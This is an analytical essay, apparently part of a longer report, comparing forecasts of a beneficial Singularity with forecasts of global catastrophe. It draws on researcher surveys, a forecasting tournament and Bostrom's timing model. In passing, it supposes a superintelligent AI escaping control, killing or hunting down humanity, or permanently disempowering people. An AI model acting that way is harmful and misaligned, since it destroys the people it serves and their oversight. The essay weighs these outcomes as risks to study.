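Measured progress has been fast. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. That length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though this is based on ratings by its own models. At OpenAI, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index. The highest score has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, by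 about 14 points a year, so the index does not yet show the accelerating progress that an intelligence explosion would involve.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He says his own forecasts were also too slow. This is a good reason to shift the later dates in the table earlier, though not necessarily to 2027. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, an international panel that reviews AI every five years agrees that few people foresaw the recent pace, but also thinks that developers are running into limits on data and computing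 power.

### What do AI researchers expect the result to be?

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to assume that machines able to do every task would exist, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The scale ran from "extremely good", such as a future in which people quickly come to live much better lives, down to "extremely bad", such as the end of the human race. The three options in between were a mostly good effect, a roughly neutral one and a mostly bad one. The answers therefore estimate how likely a good result is if such machines exist.

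In a separate 2019 survey, 524 machine-learning researchers answered using the same scale. Their median probabilities, from the best outcome to the worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. (Medians need not add up to 100%, because a different person may be in the middle for each outcome.) In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%.

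Most researchers were hopeful, but few were sure. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in 2023, down from 14% the year before. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers are very worried.

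AI Impacts ran the next wave of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median researcher answered 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

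People who work on AI safety are gloomier. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risks polled its participants, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
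| AI researchers | October 2023 | The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it covers every cause, including disasters that might happen before superintelligence. The participants also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that the future might still be good. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans were left. Either future fails the standard used here if it leaves people dead or unfree.

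The results also depend on who was asked. Many people go into AI safety because they already think the danger is large, and one participant in a discussion of the poll complained that the organisers had partly chosen guests who shared their outlook. The AI Impacts sample is much broader, but it probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less of their research than they used to. Both groups also answered before the break-ins of summer 2026. In the Cybernews poll, taken afterwards, 48.5% of respondents still expected a good long-run effect and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. Those figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and a sample of 103 people is too small to show whether opinion had changed.

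The word "catastrophic" causes similar confusion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without further safeguards. Their definition included any event that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is roughly 1/800 of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

### Should anyone trust such answers?

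O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts surveys ask the wrong question. They argue that people who build AI have no special knowledge of whether it will end humanity, and that a single probability hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views. They also note that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

A survey of researchers in the summer of 2024 yielded 4,260 responses for analysis. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of estimating probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. A further 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. Overall, 87% thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks.

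This evidence doesn't contradict the other surveys because, as Portfolio also points out, naming a main worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. The 87% combines people who expect large net benefits with people who see an even balance. It therefore shows that few researchers think AI does more harm than good, but it doesn't show how many expect a beneficial Singularity.

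The criticism applies more strongly to the numbers themselves. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about human extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, and others about the same outcome caused only by people's inability to control AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet 51% of those asked about the narrower outcome gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about the broader one. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another project, in which examples of very unlikely events led ordinary college graduates to give estimates nearly a million times lower.

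Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the method is more robust than critics think. Her team paid participants and told them little about the subject in advance, so that strong opinions about AI risk would not make people more likely to take part. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of AI that surpasses humans. This makes it unlikely that activists skewed the results, but it also means that most of the answers came from people who had not studied the question closely. The surveys' differently worded questions did at least produce similar medians, of 5% or 10%.

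The surveys are therefore good evidence that people who know the technology do not dismiss either a very good or a very bad result, but they are poor evidence for any particular probability. The answers would deserve little weight if there were a better method, but there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

### Why "not catastrophic" is weaker than "beneficial"

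A future can avoid extinction and permanent disempowerment and still disappoint, so the chance of a good Singularity is less than 100% minus the chance of catastrophe. With the safety leaders' median, that means less than 75%. Machines might make a few people very rich and leave everyone else roughly where they are now, or people might become healthier but less free. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher gave 16% to a neutral outcome and 10% to an "on balance bad" one, but only 2% to an extremely bad one.

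If survival were certain but freedom and great improvement each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of a beneficial Singularity would be 49%. Freedom and improvement probably go together to some extent, which would raise the chance. Prosperous people may find it easier to stay free. But a government that controlled superintelligent machines might no longer need its citizens' work or consent.

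The philosopher William MacAskill develops a more demanding version of this idea in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse. He calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving humanity would on average achieve only 10% of the best it could, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

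MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that one serious moral mistake can be enough to make a surviving civilisation fall far short of its potential. Past societies accepted slavery, and many people think modern factory farming is comparably bad. A rich and peaceful future society might make a similar mistake about digital minds or how to use the resources of space. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, doing badly on any one of them makes the total low. With five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, the average result is one thirty-second of the maximum, or about 3%.

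The two philosophers consider whether people might converge on the right values, or whether groups with different values might strike bargains that give each most of what it wants. They think both could help, but neither is reliable. Groups might, for instance, use threats instead of fair offers.

A critic can reply that value may not grow in this way. If a happy, free population of 10 billion is already close to the best possible world, failing to settle other galaxies loses little. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss such views but find them less plausible than many readers will. In any case, a society that ended poverty and most disease while respecting everyone's freedom would count as a beneficial Singularity in this report, even if a much better one was possible. *Better Futures* is therefore a good reason not to treat survival as success, but its 10% should not go into the formula as the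 chance of a good result.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets out the hopeful case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works many times faster than a person and exists in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. By then, people might be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, and lifespans might double.

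Amodei expects progress to be about ten times faster, rather than a thousand times, because intelligence does not remove every obstacle. Cells take time to grow, experiments need equipment, data may be scarce, and laws and habits slow people down. Clinical trials also take years, but he argues that this is often because the drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug that worked much better would need less evidence, as the Covid-19 vaccines did. His argument is convincing for many diseases but less so for ageing, where it might take decades to show that even an excellent treatment had doubled anyone's lifespan.

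He is much less confident about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace by itself, and thinks people would have to work for that outcome. Even poor countries' share of the medical and economic benefits would depend on governments and companies as well as inventions.

Amodei's essay describes what could happen if everything goes right. It makes a good case that the benefits could be enormous, but it does not estimate how likely people are to get them. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, though he has also warned about its dangers. His essay supports the "much better off" part of the definition far more than the "free" part, and he leaves the danger of losing control of the machines to other writings.

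### A rough range

None of the three chances has an agreed estimate. The table uses illustrative figures for the period to 2100 to show how much each one matters.

| | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other catastrophe comes first | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Superintelligence then arrives by 2100 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| The result is good | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Beneficial Singularity | 2% | 16% | 51% |

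The cautious and middle figures for avoiding an earlier catastrophe roughly follow the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. They are slightly too pessimistic, because those forecasts also covered disasters caused by AI. The 30% figure for arrival is the minimum that researchers' 2023 answers imply for 2077, and the middle figure is lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's 80% because human-level AI might not lead to superintelligence. The cautious figure for the result counts only outcomes that researchers called extremely good. The middle figure also counts some of the outcomes they called good on balance, and the hopeful figure counts more of them. Nobody has measured how many of those outcomes would leave people both free and much better off.

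Across the table, the chance of a good result varies sixfold, the chance that superintelligence arrives varies threefold, and the chance of avoiding an earlier catastrophe varies by less than a fifth. Better evidence about whether people can control superintelligence and share its benefits would therefore narrow the range more than another forecast of when it will arrive.

The hopeful column also combines beliefs that do not often go together. In the February poll, people who expected general AI sooner tended to give a higher chance of extinction or disempowerment, though the correlation was weak. If fast progress makes arrival more likely, it may also leave less time to make the result a good one.

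## Which of the two is more likely on present estimates?

The middle estimate for a beneficial Singularity by 2100 was 16%, within a range from 2% to 51%. The most careful attempt at a matching figure for catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe at 9% and experts put it at 20%, and the two groups never agreed. The 16% estimate for a beneficial Singularity falls between those two figures.

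### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion, and the organisers offered prizes for persuasive written reasons.

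Forecasters who correctly predict extinction cannot be rewarded after it happens. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that will not be answered for decades, but it rewards them for knowing what other forecasters believe rather than for being right about the world.

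The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Extinction here means a population below 5,000.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
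| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The expert figures for each cause come from specialists in that subject. There were about 30 specialists for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons, but only seven answered the final survey on pathogens. The rows do not add up to the totals, partly because medians need not sum and partly because forecasters answered the question about all causes separately. The superforecasters' figures for extinction from the listed causes come to less than half of their 1% total.

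The groups also disagreed about how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives roughly 2% among superforecasters and 7% among experts for nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the effects of nuclear winter may have divided the groups more than the chance of nuclear war did. For AI, the figures are 18% and 25%, which fits the argument that a hostile machine, unlike nuclear winter, could hunt down survivors.

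None of the rows separates human error from deliberate attacks. The nuclear figures, for example, cover both launches in response to a false alarm and planned attacks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) comes closest to a direct comparison, with forecasts of smaller biological disasters by 2050. Superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes and two attacks that killed at least 1,000 people each, while experts expected 0.5 escapes and 3.4 attacks. (An event with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an escape.) Both groups expected several times as many attacks as escapes, which is a reason not to count the whole risk of engineered disease as human error.

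### Why four months of discussion changed so few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had much effect on the other. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when it will be decades before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

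The format probably made matters worse. In comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant said he had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. His teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had never seen a long written exchange change anyone's mind on such a complicated subject, and wished the teams had held calls. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

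Discussion may even have widened the disagreement. The organisers kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of the debates because they feared participants would write down ideas useful to an attacker. They asked these questions only in surveys before and after the debates. By the second survey, the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens had fallen roughly tenfold, while the experts' had risen slightly. But half of the 14 biological experts did not answer the second survey, so the rise may only reflect which experts answered.

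Participants also disagreed about the evidence. On nuclear war, some teams started from a historical rate of zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two relevant events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change the result by a factor of ten or more. On AI, participants argued about whether a machine could plausibly kill everyone and why it would do so.

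The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out what divided them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. Both groups had read the same arguments, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. That gap is too large for the average, about 10%, to mean much, and hardly anyone in either group believed that figure.

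### Who has been right so far?

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Chance superforecasters had given it | Chance experts had given it |
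|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The other results do not support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology, and the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current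 trend. Forecasters with better short-run scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks.

The underestimate of AI still matters, and a survey taken after the tournament suggests how much. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if superforecasters became certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would still be a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what the AI would do, and progress on mathematics tests is weak evidence about that.

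In both groups, people who scored well at predicting others' opinions gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, compared with 3% among AI experts overall, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other's opinions, which may only mean that they belong to a small community and talk a lot.

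### Older estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known individual estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six, with most of the risk coming from AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected best guesses about disasters before 2100 from participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008.

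| Source | Outcome | All causes | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 17% | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% |

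The totals fall down the table, but this does not show that the world became safer or that people became less worried. The 2008 survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, the report contained a warning that the results should be taken "with a grain of salt" and had probably been affected by the participants' biases. An oddity in the answers supports this warning: the median respondent gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people and the same chance that it would kill everyone, which leaves no probability for a disaster that kills a billion people but not everyone.

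Ord's outcome is broader than extinction, since a permanent tyranny would count, and his period is 20 years longer. He also meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. But different definitions cannot explain the whole gap between the estimates, because Ord and the superforecasters also disagreed about which danger is worse. Ord considered engineered pathogens about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens.

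### Figures that do not belong side by side

The tournament's 9% for catastrophe is not directly comparable with the median 10% that AI researchers in one survey gave to an "extremely good" result. The researchers were assuming that machines able to do every task already existed, whereas the tournament's forecasters were estimating what would happen in the world as it is. The tournament also had no matching question about a beneficial Singularity.

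The tournament's experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority (about 42% compared with 9%). Williams warns that the biological experts are not representative of their field, because the organisers recruited some of them for their interest in existential risk.

Unusually, Ord has estimated the chances of both catastrophe and a good outcome. He gave humanity an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. But that estimate covers all time, and the future he describes need not involve superintelligence, so it isn't directly comparable to his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

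Subject to those warnings, the middle estimate of 16% is higher than either group's estimate for extinction. It is also higher than the combined figures for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which are about 5% among superforecasters and 11% among experts. Only the experts' 20% for a catastrophe from any cause is higher, and AI is the largest item in that total. The cautious estimate of 2% is lower than all of these figures except the superforecasters' 1% for extinction.

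### Which way do the biases push?

In a 2006 review of the psychology of such judgments, Yudkowsky reported that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events are each 90% likely, all seven will happen only 48% of the time. If each is 10% likely, at least one will happen 52% of the time. A beneficial Singularity needs several things to go right, while a catastrophe needs only one to go wrong, so this bias makes the Singularity seem more likely, relative to catastrophe, than it is.

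Availability, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, also tends to make people underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody remembers one. Yudkowsky cites research on people who live on flood plains and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen.

Vivid detail can inflate either estimate. In one experiment, professional forecasters thought that a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in relations between Washington and Moscow was more likely than a break in relations alone, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them. Similarly, a precise story about how a machine kills everyone or cures cancer can seem more probable than the bare claim that it might. Films add to the problem, because people who know that *The Terminator* is fiction may still recall it as though it were a historical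 event.

People also tend to judge risk and benefit by a single feeling. In experiments, people who heard that a technology was more useful concluded that it was also safer, although they had heard nothing about its safety. Yudkowsky says he once expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Their general outlook may have influenced their estimates as much as their knowledge of each subject, although someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly would have good reason to worry about all three.

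The form of the question matters most when the probabilities are tiny. Grace and colleagues cite a millionfold drop in estimates, which came from one of the tournament's public surveys. Some people in that survey gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage. An employee of the Institute thought the format would affect the main participants less, since they were used to probabilities or had already formed views. That is plausible, but the survey did not test the main participants.

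Overconfidence is a reason to distrust the smallest probabilities on either side. In a classic study, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and 43% of the right answers fell outside them. Few people have ever shown the precision that a forecast such as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030 requires.

Yudkowsky warns against using this research only on one's opponents, because anyone can find a bias in an argument they dislike. He includes himself in this, and has called his own earlier estimate of a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025 "complete gibberish". Even when we know that an estimate is probably too low, we still don't know how much to raise it.

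### A race between two hazards

A simple model shows which disagreements affect the answer. Suppose that in each year, if neither has happened yet, there is a constant chance c of a global catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence and a constant chance s that superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence comes first, the result is good with probability g.

The chance that neither event has happened after t years is e^(−(s + c)t). Multiplying this by s gives the rate at which superintelligence arrives first at time t, and adding up over all future times gives s/(s + c). Therefore:

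chance that a good Singularity comes first = sg / (s + c)

A bad Singularity comes first with probability s(1 − g)/(s + c), and another catastrophe comes first with probability c/(s + c). The table uses g = 0.7 throughout, and all its inputs are illustrative.

| c per year | s per year | Good Singularity first | Bad Singularity first | Other catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
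| 0.5% | 0.5% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 69% | 29% | 2% |

Superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within 14 years if s is 5%, and within 139 years if s is 0.5%. The slower rate leaves much more time for the other dangers to occur first. Most of the arrival forecasts fall between these two rates.

A value of 0.5% for c is high. It implies a 32% chance of catastrophe between the tournament and 2100, well above even the experts' 20%, which included AI. The superforecasters' total without AI corresponds to roughly 0.1% a year. Some yearly estimates for inadvertent nuclear war are much higher, but they count wars of any size.

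The assumed 70% chance of a good result is also generous, and "bad" in the table means only "not good", which includes outcomes short of catastrophe. Let b be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe. A good Singularity is then more likely to come first than a catastrophe of any kind if:

g − b > c/s

With values closer to the earlier middle estimates (s at 1.2% a year, c at 0.1% and g at 30%), a good Singularity comes first 28% of the time. A catastrophe comes first 17% of the time if b is 10%, and 31% if b is 25%. Those values of b are the medians that AI researchers and AI safety leaders, respectively, gave in recent surveys. The surveys asked different questions, but choosing between the estimates of these two respectable groups is enough to change which outcome is more likely.

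### How definitions and dates change the result

A stricter definition of catastrophe makes it less likely relative to the Singularity. The last two rows of the table roughly match the superforecasters' estimates for global catastrophe and for extinction, both without AI. Between those rows, the chance that the other disaster comes first falls from 17% to 2%. A looser definition has the opposite effect. The superforecasters gave about a 4% chance that a natural pathogen would kill 1% of humanity, and about the same for an engineered one. Both figures are several times their estimates for pathogens that kill 10%.

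A later deadline raises the chance of both outcomes. At 0.1% a year, a catastrophe has about a 7% chance of happening by 2100 but a 63% chance over 1,000 years, if nothing else intervenes. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that even some people who are sceptical about AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years, and the length of that period may be why. If the annual rates are constant, the deadline does not affect which outcome is more likely to come first, but it can if the rates change. Suppose superintelligence is impossible for 20 years and then has a 5% chance of arriving each year, while c stays at 0.5%. Catastrophe is more likely within the first 20 years, with a 10% chance against zero for a good Singularity, but with no deadline the good Singularity has a 58% chance of coming first.

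Counting AI mistakes as human error can reverse the result here too. In the table's third row, a good Singularity is more likely than other catastrophes, by 47% to 33%, but less likely, by 47% to 53%, if a bad Singularity counts as a catastrophic mistake. Excluding deliberate attacks lowers the estimate for error. If half of the other catastrophes in the second row were intentional, accidents outside AI would come first 25% of the time, compared with 35% for a good Singularity. Adding bad Singularities would bring the total for error to 40%.

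Like the earlier three-step formula, the model leaves out recovery after a catastrophe. It also ignores any effect of the two rates on each other. Using a single best guess for s also leaves out uncertainty about s, which can change the result substantially. If s is equally likely to be 9.9% or 0.1%, its average is still 5%, but with c at 0.5% the chance that a good Singularity comes first falls from 64% to 39%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the case in which superintelligence arrives slowly, leaving centuries for the other dangers to cause a catastrophe.

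## When is it worth taking the risk of superintelligence?

Knowing whether a beneficial Singularity is more likely than catastrophe isn't enough to decide whether superintelligence is worth the risk. Someone with a fatal illness may sensibly choose an operation with a 40% chance of success, while a healthy person would be foolish to have an unnecessary one with a 90% chance of survival. The choice depends on what would happen without the operation and whether a safer one will soon be available.

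### The great downside dilemma

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) asks when a civilisation should risk its own destruction for a technology that could greatly improve human life. He begins with Russian roulette, in which a player fires a revolver at their own head with one of its six chambers loaded at random. Most people would refuse to play for a million dollars, but someone who was poor and ill with a disease they could not afford to treat might accept.

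If the sick person has two years to live and the money would buy a cure that lets them live another 20, playing raises their life expectancy from two years to almost 17. A healthy person with 40 years left would lose nearly seven years on average and gain only the money.

Baum's historical examples differ in the same way. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb were trying to end a world war. But in 1974, a fairly calm year, astronomers at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards a star cluster 25,000 light years away. Nobody yet knows whether any aliens who received it would help or harm humanity. The astronomers faced no emergency, so they could not defend the risk as a desperate measure.

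He applies the same test to the risk of cooling the planet with reflective particles. Whether to take that risk depends on how bad global warming would otherwise become. In some scenarios, much of the world's land would at times be too hot and humid for the human body to survive. Taking the risk might be reasonable then, though it would be reckless if the planet warmed only slightly.

Some technologies, such as Baum's example of nuclear fusion power, offer large benefits without this dilemma. If narrower medical software could find most of the cures people hope to get from superintelligence, there would be much less reason to risk building it.

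### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because everyone alive is already going to die, and about 170,000 people do so every day. He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which counts the value of all possible future lives.

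The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

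This holds whenever x is below 97%. For the general version, let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m1 the chance afterwards, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. At a constant yearly chance m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth q0/m0, and launching it is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better if:

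x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0)

The first four rows of the table are Bostrom's, and the last two apply his reasoning to less favourable assumptions.

| If superintelligence works | Highest acceptable risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Everyone lives 1,400 more years | 97% |
| Everyone lives 1,400 more years, and life is twice as good | 98.6% |
| Everyone lives 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% |
| Everyone lives 60 more years, and life is twice as good | 67% |
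| Everyone lives 1,400 more years, but each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| 1% of people live 1,400 more years and the rest live 40 | 25% |

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumption of very long lives. In the last row, people still gain on average, but 99% of them share the danger and get nothing for it. All of these limits also compare launching immediately with never launching, which are not the only choices.

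### How long to wait for better odds

A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk falls steadily as researchers work on safety. Let p be the risk at any given time and r the rate at which it falls. Waiting stops being worthwhile when:

r × p = m0 × (1 − p) − m1

The left side is the yearly fall in the chance that the launch kills everyone. On the right, m0 × (1 − p) is a person's yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have saved them. The small correction m1 accounts for the value of an extra year of ordinary life, which is only 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would give them.

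If the risk, p, falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until p falls to about 19%. The best wait is therefore eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time.

| Model (risk falls 10% a year) | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch in the 50% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
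| Add a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also make later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also add diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting makes distant centuries count for less, so there is less reason to hurry towards them. A better life after superintelligence gives more reason to hurry. Additional life has diminishing returns, so ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics research, and it changes the results only moderately.

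The longest waits come when safety improves at a middling pace. In the basic model with a 50% initial risk, people should launch at once if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90%, because the work is soon done. (One entry in Bostrom's table looks like a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

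The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under the basic formula someone with ten years to live should accept a risk of 48%, and someone with 60 years to live should accept only 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first should wait four months and the second almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that anyone who gives more weight to the worst-off should generally favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

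He rejects one view that would favour the young instead, that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. He argues that people dislike great age mostly for the illness and loneliness that come with it, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people value their time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

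### A pause at the end

Researchers today work on safety without the machine they most need to study. Bostrom expects much faster progress once they have a system capable of superintelligence but not yet in general use, because they can then examine and test it. They would soon solve the easiest problems, however, and progress would slow again.

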